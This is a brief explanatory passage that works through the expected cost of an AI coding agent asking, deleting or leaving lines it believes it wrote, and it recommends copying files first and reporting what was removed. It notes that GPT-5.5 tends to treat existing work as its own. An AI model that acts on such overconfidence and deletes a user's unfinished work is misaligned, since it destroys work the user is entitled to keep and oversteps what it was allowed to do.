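If rewriting lost work takes 60 minutes, tidying takes 2 and a question takes 1, an agent that is 95 percent sure the lines are its own should ask. Deleting them would take 3 minutes on average and leaving them 1.9, both longer than asking. At 99 percent, the average for deleting falls to 0.6 minutes, so the agent can delete them without asking. This calculation depends on the agent's confidence being accurate, and GPT-5.5's tendency to treat existing work as its own suggests that an agent's confidence may be too high.

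The agent can also reduce L. If it copies the file to a separate folder before deleting anything, the user might lose 5 minutes to a mistake instead of 60, and at 95 percent the expected loss from deleting is 0.25 minutes. Copying is better than committing the user's unfinished work or moving it elsewhere, because both would disturb what the user is doing. The copy helps only if the user notices that something is missing, so the agent should also report which lines it removed and where to find them.
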